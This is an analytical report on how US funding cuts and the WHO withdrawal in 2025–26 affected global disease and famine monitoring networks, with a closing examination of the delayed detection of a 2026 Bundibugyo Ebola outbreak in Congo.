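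The groups won several times in the lower courts. In early March, the Supreme Court allowed a federal judge to make the government release up to $2 billion in frozen aid, provided that he clarified what it owed and gave it enough time (Law360, *Global Health Council et al v. Donald J. Trump et al*). An appeals court overturned part of his wider order on 13 August. He issued a new one on 3 September, and two days later both he and the appeals court refused to suspend it, according to papers filed at the U.S. Supreme Court (2025). On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended it, which let the administration withhold about $4 billion that was due to expire at the end of the month. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026.

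A court protected USAID's staff for an even shorter time. On 7 February 2025 a judge stopped the agency from putting more employees on leave, and those already on leave returned on 10 February. The order lapsed on 23 February, and the agency put most of them back on leave the same day.

Even the victories came too late to keep many projects running. Some of USAID's partners had laid off their staff or dissolved while they waited for payment, according to Enrich.

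### Whether the United States has left WHO

The United Nations Secretary-General, who holds the official copy of WHO's constitution, had circulated the American notice of withdrawal with an effective date of 22 January 2026. On that day the United States declared that it had left WHO. The HHS *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes this as a formal exit after the required one-year notice period.

WHO did not treat the withdrawal as settled. According to the legal journal Just Security, WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal, and a report by its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, concluded that members have no general right to leave. The United States is a special case because Congress, when it authorised membership by joint resolution in 1948, reserved the right to withdraw on two conditions: one year's notice and full payment of what the country owed for that fiscal year. The United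 States gave notice but has not paid. In late April 2026 Tedros said that he hoped the Americans would comply but that WHO had received nothing yet, according to *Οι ΗΠΑ δεν έχουν εξοφλήσει τα χρωστούμενα στον ΠΟΥ για να αποχωρήσουν* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

WHO puts the US debt at about $260 million for 2024 and 2025, or about $130 million a year. Just Security puts it at no less than $133 million, counting $65 million for each year and a small balance from 2023. It also notes that the United States has often paid its United Nations bills late, so the missing 2024 dues alone would not have been unusual. By either figure, the United States has not met the terms Congress set for withdrawal. A US spokesperson quoted by The Express Tribune replied that the American people "have paid more than enough to this organization", a complaint about fairness that does not address those terms.

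WHO's two governing bodies had to decide how to respond to the American withdrawal. The 34-member Executive Board, which prepares business for the other member states, met in February 2026 and took no position. According to TAG24's *World Health Organization to decide on US withdrawal in May*, Israel was the only board member to speak about the withdrawal. Its ambassador argued that the withdrawal was already effective and that forcing a state to stay would infringe its sovereignty. China, which was not on the board, said that members "cannot enter or exit at their will" and expressed astonishment that so many governments had kept silent.

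When the World Health Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, opened on 18 May, WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal of the United States or of Argentina, which had given notice soon after. Israel had proposed a resolution to approve Argentina's exit, but nobody had proposed one on the American exit. Diplomats told AFP, in a report that Hürriyet Daily News carried, that there was broad agreement to leave a "grey zone" around American membership. One European diplomat hoped the subject would "go past quietly".

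The members had reasons to leave the question open. If they approved the exit, they would accept that a country can leave without paying what it owes, and other governments in arrears would notice. If they rejected it, they would have no means of collecting the debt or making American officials return to meetings. Not deciding keeps the debt on the books and makes a return simpler. In the spring, WHO was still describing the notification as "pending consideration by WHO's Governing Bodies".

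WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and cut about 22% of its posts. The loss of US funding was the largest cause, though several other governments had also reduced their support.

### The administration's reasons

Trump gave four reasons in the executive order for leaving WHO: its handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states, and the cost. HHS repeated most of them a year later. In January 2026, Rubio and the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said more sharply that WHO had "tarnished and trashed everything that America has done for it" (quoted in Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*, 2026).

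On COVID-19, the administration accused WHO of delays in sharing critical information. WHO replied that it asked China for information as soon as it learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and that it had alerted the world by 11 January, according to The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026). The criticism has some support. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic for WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. But much of the early delay came from WHO's dependence on what the Chinese government chose to disclose, which the American withdrawal does not change.

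The charge that WHO refused to reform is too strong. Its members had agreed to raise their dues, which reduces WHO's reliance on donations with conditions attached, and in 2025 they adopted the pandemic agreement that Trump had told his negotiators to abandon. But reform has been slow. A year after adopting the agreement, rich and developing countries were still arguing over a central part of it and expected to need another year. Any member can hold up a reform of this kind, so governments are at least as much to blame as WHO's staff.

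Kennedy also said that WHO was under the influence of China, gender ideology and the pharmaceutical industry. WHO rejects this and says that it serves all its members impartially. Concern about government influence in general is reasonable, because WHO needs a country's permission to work there and so has a motive to avoid offending its government. It is harder to argue that China in particular bought influence, since Trump complained in the same order that China pays so little. By withdrawing, the United States gave up more financial influence over WHO's programmes than any other government had.

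President Trump argued that the United States paid too much to the WHO compared with China, which he said has 300% of the American population and contributes nearly 90% less. China's population is about four times the American one. The 90% figure is roughly right for total payments, but those include voluntary gifts. In 2024 China's share of membership dues was about 15%, roughly a third less than the American share of 22%. The ceiling on dues already keeps the American share below the country's share of the world economy, which is about a quarter.

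Trump had a fair point about voluntary donations to WHO. China became the largest payer of dues after the United States left, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). However, American donations were also voluntary, so the United States could have cut them to China's level without leaving WHO.

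### From CDC to the State Department in 2026

With USAID gone, CDC was the main American agency still working on disease in other countries. In May 2026 the State Department issued internal guidance that moved much of this work under its own control. CNN obtained a copy and reported on it in *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty* (Kent, 2026). The guidance centres on PEPFAR, which USAID, CDC and other agencies used to run jointly under the State Department's oversight. Under the new system, partner governments choose CDC services from a menu and pay for each one. CDC would become something like a contractor and would no longer direct the programmes.

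In September, 120 awards for CDC's HIV work were due to expire. They supported testing, clinics and laboratories serving more than 8.7 million patients. The government had renewed such awards every five years for up to 20 years. In early July, analysts at the Health Security Policy Academy, an American think tank, found that no replacements were ready for 1 October and warned of a "second global health woodchipper". Mozambique, Tanzania and South Africa stood to lose the most.

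HIV awards pay for laboratories and trained staff that also help detect outbreaks. A CDC official told CNN anonymously that State Department officials had made clear they no longer wanted to fund health surveillance systems, certain laboratory work or the training of health workers. This is again one person's account of what political appointees said in private, but it matches what Enrich described 15 months earlier at USAID, a different agency.

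The administration has also proposed ending American funding for the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas. PAHO is older than WHO and has its own constitution, so leaving WHO did not by itself end American membership in PAHO.

Meanwhile, the State Department was signing agreements with individual governments under a strategy it had published in September 2025. Zambia signed on 8 October 2026. A month later, after Democrats had won control of Congress, KJZZ's *Trump's global health strategy is emerging. What will the Democratic Congress say?* (2026) reported a clearer policy than in the chaotic first half of 2025, but much less transparency than before. The new Congress can vote more money for surveillance, but the administration might not spend it. Congress voted for global health money in March 2025, weeks after USAID cancelled most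 of the awards, and by September the Supreme Court was allowing the administration to leave billions of dollars of foreign aid unspent.

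## What happened to the standing monitoring networks

The American cuts came within a few weeks of one another, but the monitoring networks that relied on American support did not all fail at the same time. These standing networks work all year, whether or not there is an outbreak, testing samples, interviewing families or following food prices so that anything abnormal stands out. The American role in them varied widely. One laboratory network with members in about 150 countries needed only around $8 million a year from the United States, while the main famine-warning system was entirely an American government project.

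### Influenza

Influenza viruses change constantly, so a vaccine that works well one winter may work poorly the next. WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System has tracked these changes since 1952. Doctors swab patients, and national influenza centres identify the virus and send some samples abroad to a few specialist laboratories, called collaborating centres, which study how the virus is evolving. *The Fate of Flu*, by the American consumer group Public Citizen, counts 152 national centres. WHO lists seven collaborating centres in six countries, including the United States.

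The specialists mainly want to know whether the current vaccine still matches the viruses in circulation. *Report on influenza viruses received and tested* (Varsani, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Melbourne centre checks this. Technicians mix each virus with blood serum from ferrets that had caught a known strain. If the antibodies work at least a quarter as well against the new virus as against the known one, the two count as similar. In 2025 nearly all the H1N1 and influenza B viruses were similar to the vaccine strains, but only 43% of the H3N2 viruses were. Manufacturers need early notice of a mismatch because production takes about nine months. WHO therefore brings the centres together twice a year to recommend strains, in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one.

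The United States supplied much of this. WHO pays to ship many of the samples, and the United States was its largest funder. CDC's laboratory in Atlanta is a collaborating centre, where scientists sequence viruses and infect ferrets to judge which strains might cause a pandemic. CDC also paid for flu surveillance in other countries, and the countries it funded supplied about 71% of the specimens considered at WHO's strain meetings. Earlier cuts to that funding had done little visible harm. Over ten years CDC cut its flu funding per country by about 75%, but the number of specimens tested each year stayed stable.

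The break in 2025 was much more sudden. According to CIDRAP, Maria Van Kerkhove, who leads WHO's work on epidemic threats, said early that year that WHO had heard nothing from CDC since 24 January and that CDC was not reporting flu data through the usual channels. But CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, both took part in the February strain meeting, according to a Reuters report summarized by ASCP, a pathologists' society, in *CDC, FDA Participate In WHO Meeting To Discuss Flu Vaccines* (2025).

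The samples were slower to return. Demetre Daskalakis, who ran CDC's centre for respiratory diseases until he resigned in August 2025, told NPR in *Why next year's flu shot might not be as good* (2025) that CDC received 427 samples from 12 countries from February to July. That was 60% fewer samples and 65% fewer countries than in the same months of 2024, which implies roughly 1,070 samples from about 34 countries a year earlier. He said CDC normally receives about a dozen "candidate vaccine viruses" a year, which manufacturers use as raw material, but had received two by the end of August.

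These numbers come from one former official, and CDC did not comment on them. Van Kerkhove confirmed that shipments to the whole network were down, but WHO would not say by how much. In February 2026 she called the fall "a slight dip" caused by a funding problem and said shipments had resumed. WHO has a reason to sound reassuring, but both accounts could be right. A country that no longer wanted to send viruses to the United States could send them to London or Tokyo, so shipments to CDC may have fallen far more than shipments to the network as a whole.

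A collaborating centre that gets plenty of samples from its own country hardly depends on WHO's shipping money. Melbourne received 13,817 samples in 2025 and sequenced the main surface gene of 5,236 viruses. Australian laboratories sent 85% of the samples, and 21 other countries sent only about 2,000. A shortage of shipping money would do the most damage where a national laboratory cannot pay the courier itself and no collaborating centre is nearby. Coverage was already uneven before the cuts. In 2019, only eight of the world's 17 flu transmission zones sent enough specimens before the strain meeting for scientists to identify new variants reliably.

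Nobody has shown that the drop in samples made flu vaccines worse, although in theory it should. The American flu season of 2025–26 was severe, with an estimated 32 to 57 million cases, but WHO had recommended the vaccine strains for that winter in February 2025, before nearly all of the drop. The first vaccines that the missing samples could have affected were those for the southern winter of 2026 and the northern winter of 2026–27, and the northern season was only beginning as 2026 ended. On 1 October 2026, all nine voting members of the FDA's advisory committee backed the strains for the 2027 southern season, according to S K and Mahatole's *Les experts consultatifs de la FDA américaine recommandent les souches*. Arnold Monto, an epidemiologist on the panel, said the choice was easy because little had changed since the previous selection, though his judgement relies on the data the network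 collects.

CDC still takes part in choosing the strains, but it joined the February 2026 meeting in Istanbul by video, a month after the American exit from WHO took formal effect. NPR's *Why it's a bit surprising that the U.S. is attending* (2026) quotes the health department as saying that CDC's role was technical and did not change the American position on WHO. Daniel Jernigan, another senior CDC official who resigned in August 2025, thought that remote attendance would reduce American influence. Strain selection depends partly on discussion in the room, and other scientists have less reason to favour a virus circulating in America if no Americans are there. WHO (2026) invited representatives of its collaborating centres to the September meeting as well, and published *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2026) on 25 September.

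American laboratories also remained part of vaccine production elsewhere. For the 2026–27 season, the European Medicines Agency's *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition* still allowed manufacturers to use strains tested by CDC and testing materials from the American regulator. Despite fears in January 2025, the United States did not leave the flu network altogether. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, thought the administration had realized it had no other way to protect the country.

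### Measles, rubella and polio

Several infections cause a fever and a rash, so health workers need a laboratory test to confirm measles. The Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network, which WHO runs, has 760 laboratories and tests about 500,000 patient samples a year, according to Swissinfo's *WHO's global lab network faces collapse without new funding*. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, said in a Michigan Public (2025) report that the network can switch to other diseases in an emergency.

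CDC had funded the global measles laboratory network since its creation about 25 years earlier, recently at $8 million a year. The United States ended this funding as part of its withdrawal from WHO, and by March 2025 WHO's Director-General was warning of "imminent shutdown", in the words of NPR's *The Global Measles Laboratory is 'under severe threat of collapse'*. WHO's fundraising foundation launched an emergency appeal.

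News reports disagreed about how much the network depended on CDC. KUOW's *U.S. cuts funding for global network testing for measles* calls the United States its sole funder, while Pharmaceutical Executive calls CDC one of its largest. The $8 million in American funding works out to about $10,500 for each of the 760 laboratories, or $16 per sample tested. That could not pay for the buildings and technicians, so national governments and other donors must have been covering most of the running costs. The American money more likely paid for what the laboratories share, such as quality checks, reference tests and coordination. Without these, a laboratory can keep testing for some time, but its results become harder to trust and to compare with those of other laboratories.

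The network does not seem to have shut down, though the evidence is indirect. Health authorities could still rule on which countries had eliminated measles, meaning at least a year without continuous local transmission. Such rulings depend on laboratories that can tell one long chain of infection from several imported ones. Council on Foreign Relations' *Many Countries Eliminated Measles* reports that Canada lost its elimination status in November 2025. In January 2026 WHO confirmed that Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Spain, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan had lost theirs as well. However, most of these countries can pay for their own laboratories, so the rulings are weak evidence about testing in a country like Chad. A comparison of how many samples the poorest members tested in 2025 and 2026 with how many they tested in earlier years would be much better evidence.

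Polio laboratories test stool from children who suddenly become paralysed, and in many places they also test sewage, because most infected people have no symptoms. The United States supported this work with CDC specialists and donations to WHO, which Trump's order stopped. According to Enrich, USAID's political appointees also wanted the agency to do less work on polio.

The effect on laboratories is less clear. Daskalakis said in late 2025 that CDC was becoming less able to see dangerous pathogens, including polio. He was describing the information that reached CDC, and laboratories in Pakistan or Nigeria may have been testing as many samples as before. A drop in confirmed polio cases would not settle the question either, because confirmed cases also fall when laboratories test fewer children.

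### The Demographic and Health Surveys

Many poorer countries do not register every birth and death, so their governments estimate child deaths largely by asking mothers. In the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), interviewers visit a nationally representative sample of homes and ask each woman about every child she has had, including any who died and at what age. Statisticians calculate death rates from the answers. The surveys also cover vaccination, nutrition, HIV and malaria. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, countries repeated the surveys roughly every five years, and the results gave an independent check on official records.

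USAID had funded the Demographic and Health Surveys programme since 1984, supporting more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries, according to *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025), the report of a meeting held after the cancellation by PRB, an American population research organisation. The American company ICF ran the programme. The latest contract was worth $236.8 million for 2024 to 2029, or about $47 million a year, according to *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026).

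The US government cancelled the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) contract on 24 February 2025, which halted more than two dozen surveys. The cancellation also restricted access to data from surveys finished years before. King describes in *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users* how new researchers could no longer apply for access and existing users could not add countries.

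The DHS Program resumed with a new funder after four to five months without a main one. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF a three-year emergency grant to maintain the website, keep the data free and help complete some surveys, according to The DHS Program. The programme reopened registration for researchers, and its *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) announced that it would continue.

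The Demographic and Health Surveys Program is smaller than before. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* reports that 15 surveys were under way in 2026, less than two thirds of the number that the cancellation had halted, and that the programme had released six new datasets in six months. The outlook was not especially good: "Funding is slowing. Gaps remain." Countries that had never depended on USAID continued their surveys without interruption, while others were still looking for money.

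PRB also distinguishes the individual surveys from the platform behind them, which consists of the technical standards, quality checks and data archive that make a survey in Nepal comparable with one in Mali. Governments and donors can pay for the particular surveys they want, as the World Bank, UNICEF and others have done. The platform benefits everyone who uses the data, which encourages free riding. The Gates Foundation and a few smaller donors now pay for it, so one dominant funder has replaced another. The three-year grant will run out in 2028.

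A delayed survey can still recover much of the record of child mortality, because mothers interviewed in 2027 can report a child who died in 2025. But nobody can go back and measure how many toddlers were underweight in 2025, or how many adults had HIV. A country that misses a survey altogether may also spend several years planning vaccination and clinics with figures that are nearly a decade old.

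### FEWS NET

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) monitors hunger rather than disease, but malnourished children are far more likely to die from measles and diarrhoea. The United States set it up in 1985 after a famine in Ethiopia. Its analysts use satellite images and data on rainfall, harvests and food prices to forecast food shortages up to a year ahead in more than 30 countries. Aid agencies use the forecasts to buy and move food in time. In 2024, USAID used the analysts' data on the worst-affected places in Sudan's Nuba Mountains to help decide where to airdrop food.

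USAID paid for all of this through private contractors, mainly Chemonics. Kent's *A US-run system alerts the world to famines* describes how the system went offline in early 2025 after the aid freeze. The website also came down, so aid agencies lost the archive as well as new forecasts. The system resumed work in late June, after five months offline by Reuters' count and six by NPR's. The counts may differ because the restart was gradual. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* describes the contractors resuming at different times while management moved to the State Department.

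FEWS NET still had the same funder, but the funder now interfered with what it published. It has issued no reports on the hunger crisis in Gaza since autumn 2025. In the summer of 2026 the State Department ordered it to stop reporting on Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan, according to an internal email that Reuters saw. In a June brief, FEWS NET had projected that 115 to 125 million people would need food aid across the countries it covers, more than 10% of them in Yemen and 5 to 10% in Afghanistan. It also expected need in Somalia to be higher than a year earlier. Its August brief left out all three countries.

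The State Department told NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) that coverage had always risen and fallen with need, policy priorities, access and cost. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official who now runs Refugees International, thought the motive was to avoid "documenting the damage of their own decisions", because the administration had cut aid to all three countries. The timing fits his explanation but does not prove it. Need was clearly not falling in two of the three countries when the reports stopped, so the department's explanation must rest on policy priorities, access or cost. The department reversed the decision at the end of August, after public criticism, and the reports returned in September.

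Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff*, based on six people and internal emails, reported in late November 2026 that the State Department had not confirmed funding for the year that began in October. FEWS NET had already given notice to 20% of its staff. More than half of the field staff were to lose their jobs by the end of December, and the December update, one of three each year, would not appear. The contractor, Chemonics, had been covering the costs for months while it waited for reimbursement. The State Department replied that it did not intend to close the system and that funding ran through April 2027. Both accounts may be accurate, because money the department has set aside can't be used for salaries until it reaches Chemonics.

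The UN-backed Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) also monitors hunger, and UN agencies were still publishing warnings in November 2026. Associated Press' *UN warns hunger will deepen in the Middle East* reports that they expected hunger to worsen in 16 countries and listed 13 areas of Sudan as at risk of famine. But the IPC does not completely replace FEWS NET. Governments often dislike hearing that they have a famine, and the UN system works more closely with them than FEWS NET does. Sudan's government stopped cooperating with the IPC in 2024. Famine researcher Alex de Waal told Michigan Public (2025) that FEWS NET was also faster and more rigorous.

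Gaps in the two systems can coincide. In November 2026 there was no recent UN assessment of the parts of Yemen held by the Houthi armed movement, and the last nationwide projection had expired in February. People in those areas therefore appear to have had no current forecast from either system in the summer, while FEWS NET's reports on Yemen were suspended. Conflict and restricted access caused the UN's gap, and American money alone would not have removed them.

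### The research centres for emerging diseases

The Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases, or CREID, ended completely. The US National Institutes of Health set up the network in 2020 to study viruses that pass from animals to people, in the places where this is most likely to happen. Its nine centres worked at more than 100 sites. American funding ended in June 2025.

CREID was a research programme whose scientists studied which viruses were circulating in animals and people and developed tests for them. It produced no weekly case count, so no such count stopped when the programme ended. The universities and hospitals that housed its sites still exist, and some of the work may continue on other grants. The loss is mostly in preparation. When an unfamiliar virus appears, someone who already knows the local bats, the local clinics and the right test can save weeks. If that person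 has moved to another job, investigators will struggle to trace the resulting delay to a grant that ended in 2025. The cuts' effect on Ebola detection in 2026 is similarly hard to trace and needs separate examination.

### Measuring harm after losing the instruments

Cutting a monitoring network also removes some of the evidence that the cut did harm, and can make a worsening disease appear to decline. Suppose a country has 1,000 measles cases in one year and its laboratories confirm 40% of them, so it reports 400. The next year it has 1,300 cases, but half the sample couriers have lost their jobs and the laboratories confirm only 25%. The country reports 325 cases, a 19% fall in the official count, although measles has risen by 30%.

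Comparing two independent sources can catch such an error. If clinics report fewer sick children but a household survey finds more deaths, something is wrong with the clinic reports. In 2025 this became harder because several sources were weakened at once. *Global immunisation monitoring in times of drastic cutbacks*, from the European influenza science group ESWI, lists disruptions to disease reporting, laboratory information systems and household surveys in many of the same countries. The DHS, which had been the independent check on official records, stopped in the same month that many of the programmes behind those records lost their funding.

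The loss of evidence does not prove that anything bad happened. A country with fewer samples may have less disease, and a warning of collapse from an organisation that needs money is still a forecast. The strongest claims about 2025 were often made within weeks of the cuts, before anyone could have known the outcome. WHO said the measles network was about to shut down, but apparently it did not. It is reasonable to treat a change in reported disease as meaningful only if the number of tests or interviews the network carried out is known.

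Polio surveillance includes a check of this kind. Some children become paralysed for reasons other than polio, and WHO expects a country to find at least one such child a year for every 100,000 children under 15. If a district reports no polio but finds the expected number of other paralysed children, its surveillance is probably working. If it finds no paralysed children, the lack of reported polio is only weak evidence that the district is free of it. Measles programmes use a similar rule for rashes that turn out not to be measles.

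Most other systems have no such benchmark, so researchers have to use instruments that somebody else pays for. In Somalia, during the summer when FEWS NET published nothing, Doctors Without Borders surveyed camps around the city of Baidoa and found that half the children under five were malnourished and that a third of nearly 900 families were living on one meal a day. The survey is strong evidence about those camps, but it doesn't show how Baidoa compared with other Somali towns, and an aid agency could not use it to decide where to send food six months later.

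FEWS NET also shows a conflict of interest, which is a separate problem from lost capacity. The American government paid for both the food aid and the main independent measure of whether people had enough to eat. While its aid was generous, these reports helped it decide where to send the next shipment. When it cut the aid, accurate reports became embarrassing to the government, the only organisation that could stop them. Even if the State Department had good reasons for dropping the three countries, outsiders could not check them.

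### Which networks survived

| Network | What the United States supplied | What stopped, and when | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Much of the shipping money, a leading laboratory, support for other countries' surveillance | CDC's incoming samples fell 60% in February–July 2025 | Shrank, then partly recovered. CDC takes part in choosing strains, by video in February 2026 |
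| Measles and rubella | About $8 million a year | Funding ended in early 2025 | The predicted shutdown does not seem to have happened. Size of any decline uncertain |
| Polio laboratories | Money through WHO, CDC specialists | Payments to WHO ended in 2025 | Uncertain. CDC sees less than before |
| Demographic and Health Surveys | Most of the money, $236.8 million over five years | Contract ended on 24 February 2025, halting more than two dozen surveys | Restarted under another payer, smaller: 15 surveys under way in 2026 |
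| FEWS NET | All the money, and management | Offline for about five months in 2025 | Restarted under the same payer, then began to close down again. No December update |
| CREID | All the core funding | Ended in June 2025 | Stopped |

The amount of money lost does not explain this pattern very well. FEWS NET regained its American funding, yet at the end of 2026 it was in worse condition than the DHS, which never regained its own. Both had lost their only large payer, and private American contractors ran both. But the DHS could sell individual surveys to governments and donors, and its contractor was free to accept a foundation's grant. FEWS NET still belonged to the State Department, which kept saying that it would fund the system. Other donors had little reason to take over a service that its owner promised to keep, and perhaps no way to do so. The promise may therefore have done more damage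 than closure would have, although another donor might not have come forward in either case.

Several specialist influenza laboratories, known as collaborating centres, do similar work, so London, Melbourne and Tokyo could continue when Atlanta received fewer viruses. The measles network had hundreds of laboratories funded by other governments. In both cases, American money paid for links between institutions that existed without it, so WHO could look for replacement funding without having to build anything new. CREID's centres had no other main funder to keep them together as a network.

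The networks depended less on American staff than one might expect. The roughly 200 people who collect and analyse data for FEWS NET come from many countries and mostly work in regional or country offices. Those who had received termination notices by late 2026 got them because funding was late, not because the network had trouble replacing Americans. CDC's flu scientists were harder to replace, but they kept contributing. By keeping them at home, the United States mainly lost its own influence over the vaccine.

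The laboratory networks also had an authority that did not depend on Washington. After the American exit, a national influenza centre still had a WHO address for its samples, a common method for testing them and a date for the next strain meeting. FEWS NET had no such body above it, so when the State Department told it to stop reporting on Somalia, no board or group of member states could overrule the order.

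## Whether the cuts delayed the detection of Ebola in 2026

The influenza and measles laboratories test samples all year round, but detecting a new Ebola outbreak depends more on local health workers noticing that a few deaths are unusual. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in Ituri, a north-eastern province near Uganda and South Sudan. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire virus that caused most of the country's earlier outbreaks, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment. It had probably been spreading for about three months before the declaration. By early December it had killed more than 6,000 people, more than any Ebola outbreak except the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

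USAID had cancelled most of its work on emerging diseases about a year before the virus began to spread, and many former officials blamed the cuts for the late discovery. The cuts probably caused some of the delay, but other causes would have delayed detection anyway, and nobody yet has the evidence to determine how much of the delay each caused.

### From the first infection to confirmation

Nobody recorded the first infection, so its date is an estimate. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026), a CDC study, estimated it by simulating the outbreak many times. Each simulation began with one person who caught the virus from an animal. Each patient then infected a random number of others, about 2.5 on average, at intervals taken from earlier Ebola outbreaks. The researchers kept only simulations in which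 the first death came by 24 April and deaths reached 50 by 24 May, and they stopped once they had 500. The median start date of those 500 was about 19 February, and half of the start dates fell between 1 February and 8 March.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If each patient infects 2.5 others and each round of infection takes two weeks, one case grows to about 160 cases in total after five rounds, or ten weeks. If 40% of those patients die, there are about 65 deaths. Allowing another ten days for the last deaths puts the first infection in early March.

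The estimate depends on the number of deaths by 24 May, which nobody knew. Congo's public health institute had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones. When Mooring and colleagues assumed 100 deaths, their median estimate of the start moved back to 8 February, and with 200 it moved back to 29 January. Genetic evidence also points to February. A virus picks up small changes as it spreads, so the differences between patients' viruses indicate how long ago they had a common ancestor. WHO's Africa director said in August that sequencing led by a Congolese virologist put the start in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026).

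The outbreak may have begun earlier. Reuters' *A cracked coffin, a funeral and the hunt for Ebola's patient zero* (2026) describes a health ministry inquiry into the death of a pastor in Bunia, Ituri's capital, at the start of February. Doctors diagnosed a severe abdominal infection and did not test him for Ebola. His coffin cracked on the road to Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town of about 130,000 people, and residents moved the body into a new one before the funeral on 4 February. The mayor said nearly 50 people died in the following two weeks, many after fever, vomiting and bleeding.

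The number of deaths is weaker evidence than it seems, because a town of that size would have about 45 deaths in any two weeks if 9 in every 1,000 people died each year, which is roughly normal for Congo. The symptoms suggest Ebola more strongly. If the pastor did have Ebola, the virus was spreading before CDC's median date. One epidemiologist on the inquiry thought it had circulated for four to six months before mid-May.

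The evidence is firmer from late March, when the Red Cross believes three of its workers, who later died, caught the virus (Think Global Health, 2026). Provincial officials later counted at least 108 deaths in Mongbwalu in April and May, some in family clusters.

The first patient known to the authorities was a health worker in Bunia. WHO says the patient's symptoms began on 24 April. According to PBS, Congo's health minister said the patient died that day, while Africa CDC put the death on 27 April. The body was taken to Mongbwalu, where mourners touched it, believing that a mystical illness had killed the patient. A close contact died on 28 April, and two days later field tests in Bunia came back negative for the Zaire virus, according to a timeline on the website of the American radio station AM 870 The Answer. WHO learned of the deaths on 5 May, when local reports already put the toll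 at around 50. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus by sequencing on 14 May, and the government declared the outbreak the next day.

| Event | Date | Days after the median estimate of the first infection |
|---|---|---|
| First human infection (estimate) | 19 February | 0 |
| Three Red Cross workers probably infected | Late March | About 35 |
| First known patient ill or dead | 24 April | 64 |
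| WHO learns of unexplained deaths | 5 May | 75 |
| Government declares the outbreak | 15 May | 85 |

On these dates, about nine weeks, or three quarters of the delay, passed before the authorities knew of a single patient. Internal WHO documents that Reuters reviewed described "a critical four-week detection gap", according to To Vima (2026), but that covers only the time since the first known patient fell ill. Much of the public argument has been about the laboratory in Bunia and the shipment to Kinshasa, but those problems can account for only about two weeks, from the negative tests on 30 April to the positive result.

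### How large the outbreak was when Congo declared it

Africa CDC first announced 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths. WHO soon reported the same number of suspected cases but 80 suspected deaths, along with eight laboratory-confirmed cases, according to Dawn. These figures are compatible, because the larger death toll came slightly later and the eight confirmed cases were the few patients with symptoms who had tested positive.

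The laboratory figures are harder to reconcile. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) reports eight positives among the first 13 samples, which matches WHO's count. CIDRAP's *New Ebola outbreak hits Democratic Republic of Congo* reports preliminary results of 13 positives among 20 samples. CIDRAP's figure may include a later batch.

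Counts of suspected cases can be too high, because malaria and other diseases cause similar symptoms, or too low, because families bury people who never saw a doctor. Epistorm (2026), an epidemic modelling group, therefore estimated the true size of the outbreak from two infected travellers found in the Ugandan capital, Kampala, in mid-May. If only a small share of Ituri's people travel to Kampala, two infected arrivals suggest that many more people were infected in Ituri. Even assuming that Uganda had detected every infected traveller, the low end of the estimate was more than 200 infections. The upper end is much less certain because two travellers are very little data.

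By any of these counts, no earlier Ebola outbreak was as large when it was announced. Think Global Health puts the 2026 outbreak at five times the size the West African outbreak had reached when it was announced in March 2014.

The outbreak then grew quickly. WHO had counted 1,000 confirmed cases in Congo by 24 June, according to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* (2026). By 26 August its count was 5,794. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 cases across eight provinces by 17 November. The most recent count, in Herriman's *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (2026), is 12,484 confirmed cases and 6,162 deaths. Other reports from the same week give slightly lower totals, mainly because they closed on different days. Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026), for example, gives the health ministry's count of 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths.

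### What six more weeks of spread can do

Confirmed cases in Congo rose from 363 on 2 June to 1,000 on 24 June, which implies a doubling time of about 15 days. Some of that growth came from better testing, so the virus may have spread more slowly, but two weeks is still a reasonable figure for an illustration.

At that rate, six more weeks of spread means three more doublings, or eight times as many cases. An outbreak with 240 cases in mid-May would have had 30 at the start of April. If each patient had 20 close contacts (an invented figure), health workers would have had to find and monitor 600 people in April and 4,800 in May.

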